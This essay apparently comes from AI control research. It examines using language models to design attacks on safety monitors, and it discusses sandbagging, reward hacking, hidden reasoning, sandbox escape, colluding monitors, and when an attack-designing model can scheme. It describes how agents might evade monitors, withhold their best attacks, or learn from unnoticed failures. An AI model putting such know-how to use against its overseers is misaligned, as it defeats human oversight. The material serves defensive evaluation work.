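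In most sciences, later work exposes earlier errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because an overly optimistic safety case could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes the related point that researchers can often choose between direct feedback and feedback that is safe to collect, and that the most direct kind requires letting the full effects happen.

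### How much of this applies to attacks

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a future model is scheming, which a control evaluation is not designed to determine. Their argument applies only weakly to a finished attack, because looking good to a reviewer does not help a bad attack get past a monitor, and the red team can safely watch it fail in a test environment. Errors can make an attack look better than it is, for instance if faulty scoring code records a deletion that never happened. But the measured miss rate is then too high, and a developer who is told that its monitor is failing has good reason to check the result.

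The design also involves judgements that are easy to overlook. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red teaming looks clear-cut but requires deciding which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret a transcript and how to present the results. A model that makes these decisions badly can produce a low miss rate even when a reviewer would find no fault in any individual attack. For example, it might leave out an important kind of harm or build an environment where the harm is unusually easy to spot. People can reduce this risk by choosing the harms and writing the scoring rules themselves. Both take little work compared with searching for attacks, so people can do them carefully.

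The argument applies most strongly to completeness. An unsuccessful search produces a log of failed attacks and perhaps the model's summary of what it tried. A log of 500 failures looks thorough even if 450 are variations on one idea. If the model's training rewarded it for pleasing human judges, the summary will probably be persuasive whether or not the search was broad.

Running more searches helps less than it seems to if they all use the same model. Suppose each search has an even chance of finding a particular weakness. If ten searches are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. But suppose the model never finds one weakness in ten, however many times it searches. Then the chance that all ten searches miss a randomly chosen weakness is at least 10%, and a thousand more searches with the same model would not bring that chance below 10%.

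Shared blind spots can even make a search look complete. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. A red team could do the same with two searches. If one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The searches have found 25 between them, so about five remain. But if two copies of one model ran the searches, both might find the same 14 weaknesses. The estimate would then fall to about 21. The searches would also have found 21 between them, so the team would wrongly conclude that none were left.

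Control evaluations partly avoid this problem because the developer needs to find only the weaknesses that the deployed agent could exploit. If the same model does both the search and the deployed work, it may also miss in deployment any attack it missed in the search. Even then, this isn't certain, because the agent may come across things in its real work that the test environment did not contain. The reasoning no longer applies once the developer deploys a stronger model.

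A purely human red team can't show that its search was complete either, and adding realistic automated attacks to its own does not weaken its lower bound on how well an attacker could do. The developer is worse off only if it trusts the larger search too much, or if it uses automation to replace people who would have tried other attacks. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* argues for using automation to complement human judgement, partly to protect human expertise. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* cites studies of red teaming in which automation widened coverage but lacked the understanding of context needed to identify real-world harms.

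The red team can also test the search by planting weaknesses in a copy of the monitor and counting how many the model finds. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for automated research, in which an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and reviewers try to catch them with AI help. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted weaknesses, the team can use that measured success rate instead of relying on the model's account of how thorough it was. But people chose those 50, so the rate may be much lower for weaknesses that nobody thought to plant.

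## Testing whether a model can devise a strategy unaided

A search for planted weaknesses tests whether a model can find weaknesses that people have already thought of. A developer also needs to know whether the model could devise a way past the safeguards on its own. If it could, a red team could rely on it more to plan attacks, but a misaligned copy of the model in deployment might also devise attacks without help.

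### What counts as help

A claim that a model devised a strategy "unaided" is hard to interpret unless the testers specify what information and help it had. They may have given it a goal, a description of the safeguards, hints, or feedback on earlier attempts. Even without these, the model can draw on any published research it learned in training.

In a control evaluation the testers always supply the goal, because they can't wait for the model to form one, but they can choose how specific it is. Telling the model to delete every stored copy of a particular AI model gives it a target, while telling it to do the company serious harm leaves it to work out what would do the most damage and what it could reach. A model that plans well for the first goal may not know how to start on the second.

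Deciding what counts as help is harder for information about the safeguards. Suppose the testers leave a description of the monitor in one of several hundred files in the test environment. A model that finds the file has the same information as one given the description in its instructions, but it also had to realise that the information was worth looking for. Without such a file, a model might still correctly assume that something reads its transcripts, because it learned in training that developers often arrange this.

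Testers can measure how much a hint helps by running the test with and without it, and the hint may help less than they expect. The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test in which models try to recover findings that the testers have withheld from safety papers. For one paper, five of the seven withheld findings concerned the same training technique, so it was debatable whether to mention the technique at the start. But revealing the first of these five findings did not substantially raise the models' chances of recovering the rest, even with 64 tries.

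Feedback is a different kind of help. If a model learns after each attempt whether the monitor flagged it, it can improve without understanding why. In Anthropic's first trial of automated red teaming, a Claude model defeated a monitor of training data after enough attempts, but this result doesn't show what the model could have done on its first attempt.

Published research is the hardest source of help to exclude, because testers can't remove what a model read in training. Even with no hints in its instructions, a model might produce a strategy from a published paper instead of devising one itself.

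In a control evaluation, a model should count as working unaided if it has nothing, apart from the goal, that the deployed agent would lack. Research it absorbed in training then counts as its own, and a description of the safeguards isn't help if the agent could easily find one in the company's documents. A hint from the red team is help, and so is feedback from fifty failed attempts if the developer would shut the agent down after the first. Testing whether models can produce new ideas requires a stricter standard that also excludes published strategies.

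### Planning, carrying out and choosing

An agent that does harm on purpose has to choose to do it, think of a workable plan and carry the plan out. If each chance below assumes that the earlier steps went well, then:

chance of a successful attack = chance of choosing to attack × chance of a good enough plan × chance of carrying it out

Suppose these chances are 1%, 20% and 90% for some agent. Left to itself, it succeeds 0.18% of the time. If testers instruct it to attack, the first chance rises to nearly 100% and it succeeds about 18% of the time. If they also give it a good plan, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Treating that 90% as a measure of the agent's strategic ability would badly overestimate it.

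To find out which step holds a model back, testers can swap the planner and the executor. The results might look like these invented ones:

| | Skilled people carry it out | The model carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people write the plan | 80% | 75% |
| The model writes the plan | 15% | 14% |

This model follows a plan almost as well as people do but rarely writes a good one. Planning and execution can never be fully separated, because a ten-line plan leaves many decisions to whoever carries it out, and a capable agent revises its plan when something goes wrong. The testers therefore have to decide in advance how detailed a plan must be.

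A model can also devise a strategy but fail to carry it out. *Watching Agents Work*, an audit of AI agents in hacking exercises by the security company ProjectDiscovery, identifies the bottleneck as "getting from knowing to doing". Testing those agents only on written plans could make them look more dangerous than they were.

Propensity tests measure what a model chooses to do. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) changed twelve features of the environments in which models worked and measured how each affected unsanctioned behaviour. Six of the features were strategic and six were not, which helps show how far strategic considerations explain a model's behaviour. A model could score highly on such a test and still be a poor strategist, because it can break a rule without a plan for avoiding detection.

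### What a failure can mean

A model may fail to produce a workable strategy because it is unable to, because the testers did too little to draw out its ability (weak elicitation), or because it is sandbagging. An attacker may be weak for the same three reasons. The model may also have refused the task.

Outright refusal is the easiest to spot, but testers still have to decide how to count it. AISI recently tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits an agent's access, without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox. That figure leaves out refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it succeeded in about 16% of all runs there.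 The 45% figure is the better guide to ability, unless the model refused the cases it would have found hardest. Testers can check for this by running a version that the developer has trained not to refuse.

Weak elicitation is more common than testers would like. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and the soaring cost of computing power are putting pressure on evaluators as models' abilities become harder to measure. A hurried evaluator may try only one set of instructions. Because a test can miss abilities a model has, the ProjectDiscovery audit treats every success rate it reports as a lower bound. The audit tried to distinguish abilities the model lacked from those a particular run had failed to draw out, but two ways of measuring the boundary disagreed by a factor of about five.

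Testers can also increase the effort and see whether the score rises. If a model devises a workable strategy in 5% of trials with an hour's work, 12% with four hours and 30% with sixteen, the testers have not yet found its limit. A score that stays at 5% is better evidence of inability, though the score could also stay flat because the model is holding back.

Testers can look for sandbagging by changing what the model stands to lose from a high score. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A large gap between the two conditions would be hard to explain by inability. Testers can also give the model a harmless planning problem that has the same structure as the attack problem but doesn't mention monitors or attacks. If a model solves 60% of the harmless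 problems and 5% of the attack problems, it probably has more of the skill than it showed, although it might lack some knowledge that only the attack problems require. AISI compared ten other methods in an exercise it reported in December 2025.

*Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. It adds that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3-Codex to help debug the models' own evaluations, so a misaligned model could sabotage the test itself. Using a different model for debugging would reduce this risk.

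### What a success can mean

A model that produces a working strategy may have invented it, recalled it, or found it by trial and error. It may also have exploited a fault in the scoring. Bengio and colleagues report that such reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without achieving the intended goal, already makes it harder to measure what models can do. Rerunning the strategy will usually expose reward hacking.

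Trial and error can look like skill if the report leaves out the number of tries. Suppose a model picks at random among fifty plans, only one of which works. It has a 2% chance of succeeding on the first try, but a 73% chance (1 − 0.98^64) of succeeding at least once in 64 independent tries. If it remembers which plans failed, it will find the right one by the fiftieth try. A deployed agent that gets only one try would still fail 98% of the time. Reporting the first-try success rate alongside the best result shows how much the model depends on repetition. Testers can also try the finished strategy against a monitor that gave no feedback during the search. If the strategy fails there, the model probably fitted it to the first monitor's quirks.

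To tell whether a model is devising a strategy or recalling one, testers need safeguards that it can't have read about, such as a design that they finished after the model's training ended and never published. If the model succeeds half the time against familiar designs and almost never against new ones, it was probably relying on memory. A small drop is ambiguous, because the new design may be harder. The testers can estimate how much harder by giving both designs to skilled people who haven't seen either.

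Even a first-try success against an unpublished safeguard doesn't establish that the idea was original, and people also build new plans largely out of old ones. A more practical test is to ask the model which changes to the safeguard would make its strategy fail, then make those changes and check its predictions. A model that predicts the results well understands why the strategy works, wherever the idea came from, and could probably adapt it. That understanding matters more to a developer planning next year's safeguards than to one about to deploy the agent, because a borrowed strategy does just as much harm as an original one.

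### Direct tests of strategy

Few studies have tested strategic ability directly. In *Subversion Strategy Evaluation*, Charlie Griffin presents a 2024 evaluation in which models did poorly at devising strategies against control measures but improved significantly when given planning documents. Those models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The improvement suggests that they could use strategic thinking they hadn't produced themselves. It doesn't prove that they couldn't produce it, since they might have written similar documents with more time or better instructions.

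A newer study, *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (2026), found that models reliably carried out attack plans but struggled to write covert ones, and that their gains from a monitor's feedback carried over only partly to a stronger monitor. The planning model struggled even though it had human-written examples, which most deployed agents would lack. This looks like the pattern in the invented table above, but the quality of the plans may not explain the whole difference between people's results and the model's, because the human-written plans were for different tasks and a different model carried them out. The people who wrote them also put in substantial effort, and a model given as much time might have done better.

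Both studies therefore point to planning as the weaker step, two years apart. Neither shows how long it will stay that way.

### Evidence about the wider abilities

Devising a strategy is only one of the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues list several that researchers have proposed, including deception, evading oversight, persuasion, and theory of mind, which is the ability to infer what people believe and want. Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level, so a test of strategy has no agreed pass mark. If a model devises a workable plan in 20% of trials, that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is dangerous.

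In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not use these abilities together over long periods in the real world. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which draws on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is somewhat less reassuring. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so a developer should not rely on either assessment for a model released this winter.

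Much of the published evidence is also poor. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Risto Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They asked whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered its full scope, and produced results that would hold in real deployment. None did well on the last question. Overall, they rated loss of control as only "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. The rating was weak because the evaluations were limited, not because they showed that models lack the abilities.

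Uuk and colleagues describe some problems similar to those above. In experiments on strategic deception, the model may have been pursuing a goal or only reproducing a familiar pattern under artificial instructions. Tests of what models know about themselves often can't separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so abilities may have improved since. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, yet the evidence was still weak. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. If so, a low rating could persist even if the danger grew.

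How hard it is to devise a successful strategy also depends on how much a monitor can see. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) examined five sources of information for overseers, including models' behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity. Written reasoning is particularly valuable because if an agent has to write out its plan, the monitor can read it. An earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors that read this reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and that frontier models were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

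Two tests illustrate the decline in monitorability that AISI reported in December 2026. One measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, as 凤凰网 reports, while the best earlier model had reached about six. In the other, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that can solve a mathematics problem without writing out its working may not be able to plan an attack that way, and AISI has no figures on how often models omit such content in ordinary use. Still, both results make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that a model isn't planning something or sandbagging.

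In the sandbox test, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models succeeded in fewer than 15%. The newest model AISI tested, which it identifies only by the code name DERWENT, succeeded in 32%, so newer models have not always done better. The monitor saw only the models' actions, and it caught nearly every attempt in the cases that required the most complex operations. The models may therefore have succeeded more because the defences were weak than because their strategies were sophisticated.

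## Whether a model able to design attacks is already able to scheme

Developers would like AI systems that are good enough to do useful safety research but too weak to scheme well. Such a model could test safeguards for weeks without anyone worrying that it was secretly sabotaging the tests. There may be no such model for attack design, because working out how to get past a monitor seems very similar to working out how to deceive overseers.

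### Trusting a model because it is weak

In *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023), Buck Shlegeris explained why control researchers trust weak models. Researchers can't reliably tell whether a model is hiding its aims, but they can measure how well it could hide them. Shlegeris suggested a quiz on how a misaligned AI should go about a betrayal and on the model's own situation, such as how much of its code a person reads before running it. Testers would train the model on part of the quiz, which makes it hard for the model to feign ignorance, and score it on the rest. A model that still did badly could hardly carry out a long deception, even if it were misaligned.

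A test like this can rule out scheming only by showing that a model is too weak to scheme. The better a model does, the less sure the testers can be that it isn't scheming, and at some level of ability the test can no longer rule it out.

Researchers have set different thresholds for when a model is able to scheme. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a model needs two abilities to do severe harm by scheming: basic situational awareness, which means finding out facts about its own deployment and using them, and the stealth to get around oversight as well as the top 5% of people can. They set the bar for stealth that high because ordinary workplace oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers. They wrote five stealth challenges and eleven situational awareness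 challenges, and consider a model safe by this argument if it passes fewer than four of the stealth challenges or fewer than nine of the others. The 2025 models they tested were well below both limits.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also combines stealth and situational awareness, but requires less stealth. A model reaches Google's threshold when it understands its deployment and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

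The threshold could be even lower. A commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that a workable strategy for scheming needs only basic knowledge and little strategic skill, and that GPT-4 could almost think of one without writing out its reasoning. Someone replied, agreeing that GPT-4 was close to a cautious threshold but arguing that a model too weak to answer the quiz questions would be unlikely to think of scheming at all. This exchange was in 2023, so today's frontier models are far past any threshold near GPT-4's level.

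It is also unclear how much safety work developers could get out of models below the threshold. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, a 2025 LessWrong post, predicts that the best trusted models will become much more capable than that year's models, but acknowledges that they may not. It also predicts that automated researchers will run many of their experiments on small models because computing power will be scarce. In its example, an experiment takes a million runs of a model, and the AI researcher needs a thousand runs to set it up. The researcher could reasonably use ten times as many setup runs to find an equally useful experiment for a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power per run. The total computing power used would then fall by a factor of about 50.

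This is less encouraging for attack design than it sounds, because the small model in the example is the subject of the experiment. The AI that designs the experiment may be as large as ever, and it has to work harder. Inexpensive experiments on weak models therefore don't show that a weak model could design them.

### The argument and what it establishes

The argument against the hope, as it applies to attack design, has four steps:

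1. Strong safety testing needs strong attack design.
2. Strong attack design needs reasoning about what overseers notice and how they respond.
3. Scheming needs the same reasoning.
4. So a model good enough for the work is past the trust threshold, and a developer can't trust it for being weak.

The second and third premises are only that both activities need this reasoning. Lawyers and novelists both need to write well, but most lawyers couldn't write a good novel. So even if the premises are true, a model that designs attacks might be unable to scheme.

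The developer trusted the model because it seemed to lack a skill that scheming requires. If the model turns out to have that skill, the developer needs another reason to trust it, even without proof that the model could scheme. That reason might be some other ability that the model lacks, or evidence about what the model is trying to do.

### Leaving the ideas to people

People can supply a red team's ideas for attacks, so the model only has to do work that takes less insight. Something like this is already common. In *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks*, for example, people led the search for attacks and AI tools helped to generate and refine them.

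A weak model may be quite good at designing attacks. Bruce W. Lee, in a short post on LessWrong, expects developers to automate narrow safety tasks first, such as running behavioural tests or checking code for sabotage. Lee thinks a model needs to be competent at the particular task and reliable in unfamiliar cases of it. Lee also expects weaker models' abilities to stay uneven. A model might be excellent at adapting a known attack to a new environment but hopeless at thinking of a new one. Such a model could help a red team a lot without coming near the threshold for scheming.

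Relying on human ideas works only while people have the best ones. Once agents can think of attacks that people can't, which AISI thinks may happen soon, a red team limited to human ideas will underestimate those agents, and the first premise will apply to the model as well as to the team. The red team also loses much of the speed that made automation attractive, because it has to wait for people's ideas. Human ideas can therefore postpone the problem, which still helps a developer that has to test a model this winter.

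### Search in place of insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues for a broader version of the second premise, that any AI working on alignment has to operate in many dangerous domains. Carlsmith quotes his list, which includes human psychology, game theory, computer security and detailed thinking about how AI systems fail. Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than narrower sciences do, and that this is a reason to automate those sciences instead. But the training text of frontier models already covers all these subjects, and Carlsmith thinks the added risk of having the models work on alignment is worth taking. Attack design is probably the clearest case of what worries Yudkowsky, since the model has to apply several of these subjects at once against a particular set of safeguards.

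A model may not need to understand a monitor to find an attack that gets past it. Someone who knows nothing about locks can open a four-digit combination lock by trying all 10,000 codes. Similarly, because attacks are easy to score, a model that tries many and learns its score after each one might find a good attack without knowing why the monitor missed it.

How far search can replace insight depends on how much information the score provides. Suppose an attack requires ten decisions, each with five options, only one of which works. That makes 5^10, or nearly 10 million, combinations. If the model learns only whether the whole attack succeeded, it will need about 5 million attempts on average. But if the score is the number of correct decisions, the model can change one decision at a time and finish in about 40 attempts, which even a model with very little insight could do.

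In a real attack, the model has to think of the options itself instead of choosing from a list of fifty. To do this, a language model draws on whatever it knows about overseers, even if it never writes that knowledge down. So a search with feedback can reduce how much reasoning a model needs, but probably not to zero. The red team can get some idea of how much reasoning is still needed by removing the feedback. If a model succeeds in most searches with feedback and almost never without it, its success came mostly from the search. If it does nearly as well without feedback, the second premise holds for that model.

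### What else a schemer needs

A model that reasons well about overseers still lacks some of what a schemer needs. A red team gives its model a harmful goal, but a schemer must have a goal of its own, recognise an opportunity to pursue it, and behave well everywhere else.

*Trustworthy and untrustworthy models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how much scheming could involve, using the example of a monitor that secretly cooperates with the agent it is meant to watch. Such a monitor would probably keep track of whether the situation was real or a test, whether the agent's escape would benefit the monitor, and whether people would notice its failure to report. It would have to have goals beyond its immediate task. It would probably also have been planning during its own training and testing, because otherwise its developers would have caught it. An attack designer needs almost none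 of this, since it knows it is in a test and its only goal can be the next score.

Carlsmith similarly thinks a schemer must plan, understand its situation and have long-term goals, and he doubts that alignment research requires an agent with all three traits. The field may have a long-term goal, but each AI could work on a limited task with a near-term goal. Developers might also be able to separate these traits, for example by using a model that plans well but knows little about its own situation. Phuong and colleagues likewise argue that a model with excellent stealth is still safe if it lacks basic situational awareness.

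These gaps are smaller than they look. Having an aim is not a skill, so lacking one is no reason to call a model weak. "Basic" situational awareness doesn't require much, and models that recognise when testers are evaluating them already have some. Hiding may not take much skill either. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that people routinely seem more committed to their employers' goals than they are, and that models learn to imitate people. A model could therefore have picked up the habit from its training text without working out the strategy itself.

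Some untrustworthy models would hardly need to plan. *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* describes "opportunists", which act like well-behaved models until they see a good chance to gain power. An opportunist might not know that it would take the chance, so it wouldn't be lying if it told its developers it was honest. The post treats these models as relatively harmless because they aren't following a plan to undermine the safeguards, though a later note on it withdraws full support for its classification. Still, the ability to design attacks would make an opportunist much more dangerous.

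The last difference is that a red team's model can fail hundreds of times and try again, while a schemer may have to succeed the first time. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Tom Davidson argues that this is a large handicap for the schemer. If one model has spent a long time designing a set of safeguards, Davidson expects that another would have to be much smarter to cause a catastrophe undetected on its first try. If so, a model that is weak on any single attempt could still help build defences against a stronger one, given enough time.

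But a deployed agent may get more practice than this suggests, because overseers don't notice every failure. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed, and c the chance that the overseers catch it. Otherwise, the attempt fails and nobody notices. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught, and its attempts are independent, then:

chance of succeeding before getting caught = p ÷ (p + c)

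With p at 0.25% and c at 50%, the agent succeeds before being caught only 0.5% of the time. If c falls to 5% because the overseers overlook most of the clumsy attempts, that rises to 4.8%. An agent that learned from its undetected failures would do better still. Developers therefore have good reason to investigate failed attacks, even harmless ones.

A schemer could also learn an attack from another model's search. One copy of a model may need 400 attempts to find an attack, but another copy that reads about the attack can use it on the first try. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* offers its attack transcripts only to credible safety and security researchers, and it includes a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find a document and keep it out of training data. Without such precautions, a successful search could give later models a skill that the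 original model didn't have.

### Motive and supervision

A model that can design attacks and is able to scheme may still not do so. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (January 2025) estimated a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete would be scheming. That is far too high to ignore, but it implies that even these very capable systems would probably not be scheming.

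Carlsmith considered it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. Carlsmith argued that if AI progressed quickly, the first models able to do most expert work would be trained with similar methods, so they might not scheme either. Carlsmith also reported the opposite view, that any AI doing serious science at the level of top researchers would scheme by default. On one version of this view, such an AI would ask what it really wanted and discover that it wanted something other than what people want. Carlsmith didn't try to settle the matter, but noted that the view makes strong predictions about which kinds of science people could get from models that don't scheme.

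A developer can also use a model without knowing its motives, by relying on control. Redwood Research argues in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that developers could control the first AIs with transformative uses without a fundamental research breakthrough. Google similarly keeps using models that pass its threshold, but periodically assesses the remaining risk based on the models' tendencies and abilities and its own defences. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

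Carlsmith goes further and considers getting research out of AIs that really are scheming. People would have to check the work well enough to catch sabotage, stop the AIs from holding back, and prevent them from doing harm in other ways. Carlsmith finds the prospect frightening and thinks developers heading towards it should first look for a different plan.

Attack design meets two of these conditions fairly well. People can check an attack by running it, and the model that designs it can work in isolation, with no access to anything valuable. The remaining condition is much harder to meet, because a scheming model could withhold its best attack.

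So developers lose an unusually convenient kind of evidence when they use models past the threshold, but the fourth step doesn't show that they must avoid such models. A model too weak to scheme is safe whatever its goals, and a test of ability can establish that it is too weak. Past the threshold, developers depend on evidence about the model's motives, which a capable schemer could fake.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that it could not undermine the assessment behind that finding. If a later model could undermine the assessment, Anthropic would have weaker grounds for making both claims about that model.

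### Which ability comes first

How much this matters depends partly on which abilities AIs develop first. Carlsmith expects that AIs able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research as well as top human experts. Such AIs would probably have to solve alignment themselves eventually if they wanted to build more capable systems that shared their goals. Carlsmith concludes that somebody would probably have AIs capable of this research for at least some time before a loss of control.

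A reader disagreed in the essay's discussion, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably have a better chance of seizing control than of doing alignment research. Stalin, after all, took over a country without being much of a scientist. The reader added that AIs doing research for people might have to work under burdensome safety restrictions, while AIs attempting a takeover would not.

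Carlsmith conceded that AIs might at some point be able to take over but not to do top-level alignment research, particularly if their plan didn't involve building more capable AIs. He did not consider this the most likely case. On the restrictions, he agreed that AIs outside human control would have an advantage, but pointed out that they would first have to escape.

If Carlsmith is right, models will be able to do the research before they can seize control, or at the same time. Developers then get a chance to use the research, though perhaps a short one, because the claim implies nothing about how long the interval lasts. They could also waste the chance by failing to get the model to do its best work or by not giving it enough computing power.

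On the reader's view, developers may have models that could seize control before they have any that could do top-level alignment research. They would then have to rely on safeguards, so they would need good control evaluations at a time when AI could give them only limited help with alignment.

Attack design could come earlier than both, because it is a much narrower job than alignment research, and getting one harmful task past one monitor is far easier than seizing control and keeping it. A red team could therefore have useful AI help well before the worst danger arrives, whether Carlsmith or the reader is right. The team might not be able to trust the model that helps, though, because a model could also learn to scheme long before it could take over anything. Models might even be able to scheme before they can design good attacks, if scheming takes as little skill as some of Shlegeris's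 commenters believed.

### A model that needs hundreds of attempts

A model might search for attacks in an isolated environment, where it learns after each attempt whether the attack succeeded and whether the monitor flagged it. If about one attempt in 400 works, and we assume for simplicity that the model doesn't improve between attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one working attack in 400 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,000.

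This model partly satisfies the first premise because it is useful to a red team. An attack that works reveals a real weakness, even if many earlier attempts failed. But the model may miss other weaknesses no matter how long it searches, so the developer would learn little about how the monitor would handle a much stronger agent.

The second premise looks doubtful here. The model must know enough about overseers to propose attacks that aren't absurd, but a 0.25% success rate suggests that it understands little about which ones will work. If its success rate instead rose steadily during the search, it would be learning something about the monitor. Its chance of succeeding on the first attempt would then be lower than 0.25%, but it might do much better against the next monitor.

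The third premise fails in an important respect. A schemer that had to succeed on its first try would fail 99.75% of the time. Phuong and colleagues gave each model 50 attempts at every challenge, and this schemer would have an 88% chance of failing all 50. Testers would reasonably conclude that it was bad at stealth. A developer could then trust the model because it seemed weak and still get attacks from it, which would be impossible if the argument were right.

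The model might still do well on Shlegeris's quiz, because knowing how a betrayal should go is different from carrying one out. A cautious developer would then treat it as past the threshold and rely on the objections to the fourth step. The developer could supervise the model, keep it away from real systems and look for evidence about its motives. These precautions would be fairly easy with a model that so rarely succeeds on a single attempt.

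The difficulty comes with the next model. A red team wants a designer that needs fewer attempts, because each one takes time and computing power. But the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ p, so a model that needs fewer is also more likely to succeed on its first try. If an attempt costs $5, the figures look like this:

| Chance that a single attempt works | Average attempts per working attack | Average cost per working attack |
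|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 400 | $2,000 |
| 2.5% | 40 | $200 |
| 25% | 4 | $20 |

The model in the last row is a hundred times cheaper to use than the one in the first, and a hundred times more likely to get an attack through without practice. A developer that wants to keep trusting its attack designer because it is weak has to pay for the extra attempts. Many developers could afford $2,000 per attack, but they would have to keep using the weaker model when a stronger one is cheaper, and accept that the weaker one may never find the attacks that a stronger agent would try first.

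## Which model to trust with the attacker's part

A red team with a weak trusted model and a strong untrusted one has to choose which will look for attacks. The trusted model will probably do its best, but it may never think of the attacks a frontier agent would use. The untrusted model might think of them, but if it is scheming, it has a reason to withhold them, because the developer will defend against any it reveals.

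Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists a risk of this kind, diffuse sandbagging on safety research, first among six specific routes to harm. The model would do slightly worse work than it should across many projects.

Anthropic gives two reasons to trust a weak model besides its weakness. The model comes from an earlier generation, which people have tested for longer, and misalignment may appear only in more capable models. A long record of good behaviour is some evidence that a model can be trusted, but it mostly covers ordinary work, such as writing code, which gives the model few occasions to withhold an attack.

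### What a failed search is worth

The choice of attacker matters most when the search finds nothing. Say the developer thinks there is an even chance that the monitor has a serious weakness, and let f be the chance that the attacker finds and reports the weakness if it exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

chance that the weakness exists after a failed search = (1 − f) ÷ (2 − f)

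With some invented values of f, the results look like this:

| Attacker | f | Chance that the weakness exists after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak trusted model | 30% | 41% |
| Strong model, certainly trying | 90% | 9% |
| Strong model, with a 20% chance of holding back | 72% | 22% |
| Strong model, certainly holding back | 0% | 50% |

On these figures, a strong model that might be holding back is a better searcher than the weak model if the chance of that is below two-thirds. At two-thirds, it reports the weakness no more often than the weak model does.

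But if the attacker is another copy of the deployed agent, the evaluation's assumption that the agent is hostile applies to the attacker too, so it is safest to use the last row. The 22% in the third row depends on the model probably being honest, and the evaluation was supposed to work without that assumption. A failed search therefore provides a little evidence if the weak model ran it and none if the strong copy did. A developer who wants a forecast instead of an upper limit can still use the third row, but its control evaluation then depends partly on its evidence about alignment, and an error in that evidence would undermine both the control evaluation and the case for alignment.

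A strong model from another company may be less likely to protect the agent. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models of their own family more considerately than others, for example by comforting a struggling agent or giving up computing time for it. This is weak evidence, since comforting an agent is very different from hiding its weaknesses, and nobody has established that such consideration leads current models to collude.

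### What a success is worth

A successful search is much more informative than a failed one, because an untrusted model can withhold an attack but can't fake one that works when rerun. The developer can therefore accept a strong model's successes without trusting the model, provided the rerun uses copies of the environment and scoring code that the model never touched.

It makes sense to use both models. The strong model searches for weaknesses, and the developer fixes what it finds. The weaker, trusted model searches separately, and if it finds none, that provides modest reassurance. The two searches also check each other. Suppose a strong model doing its best would find nine in ten of the weaknesses that the trusted model finds. If its misses are independent, the chance that it would miss three particular ones is one in a thousand. A red team that saw it miss all three should suspect that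 it was holding back, or at least that it had an odd blind spot.

Training can make it harder for the strong model to hold back. If the red team rewards the model whenever an attack works, training will reinforce any good move the model makes, even by accident. But training can't reinforce a move the model never tries, and a schemer could avoid trying its best ideas. People can write demonstrations that make the model practise particular moves, but they have to think of those moves first.

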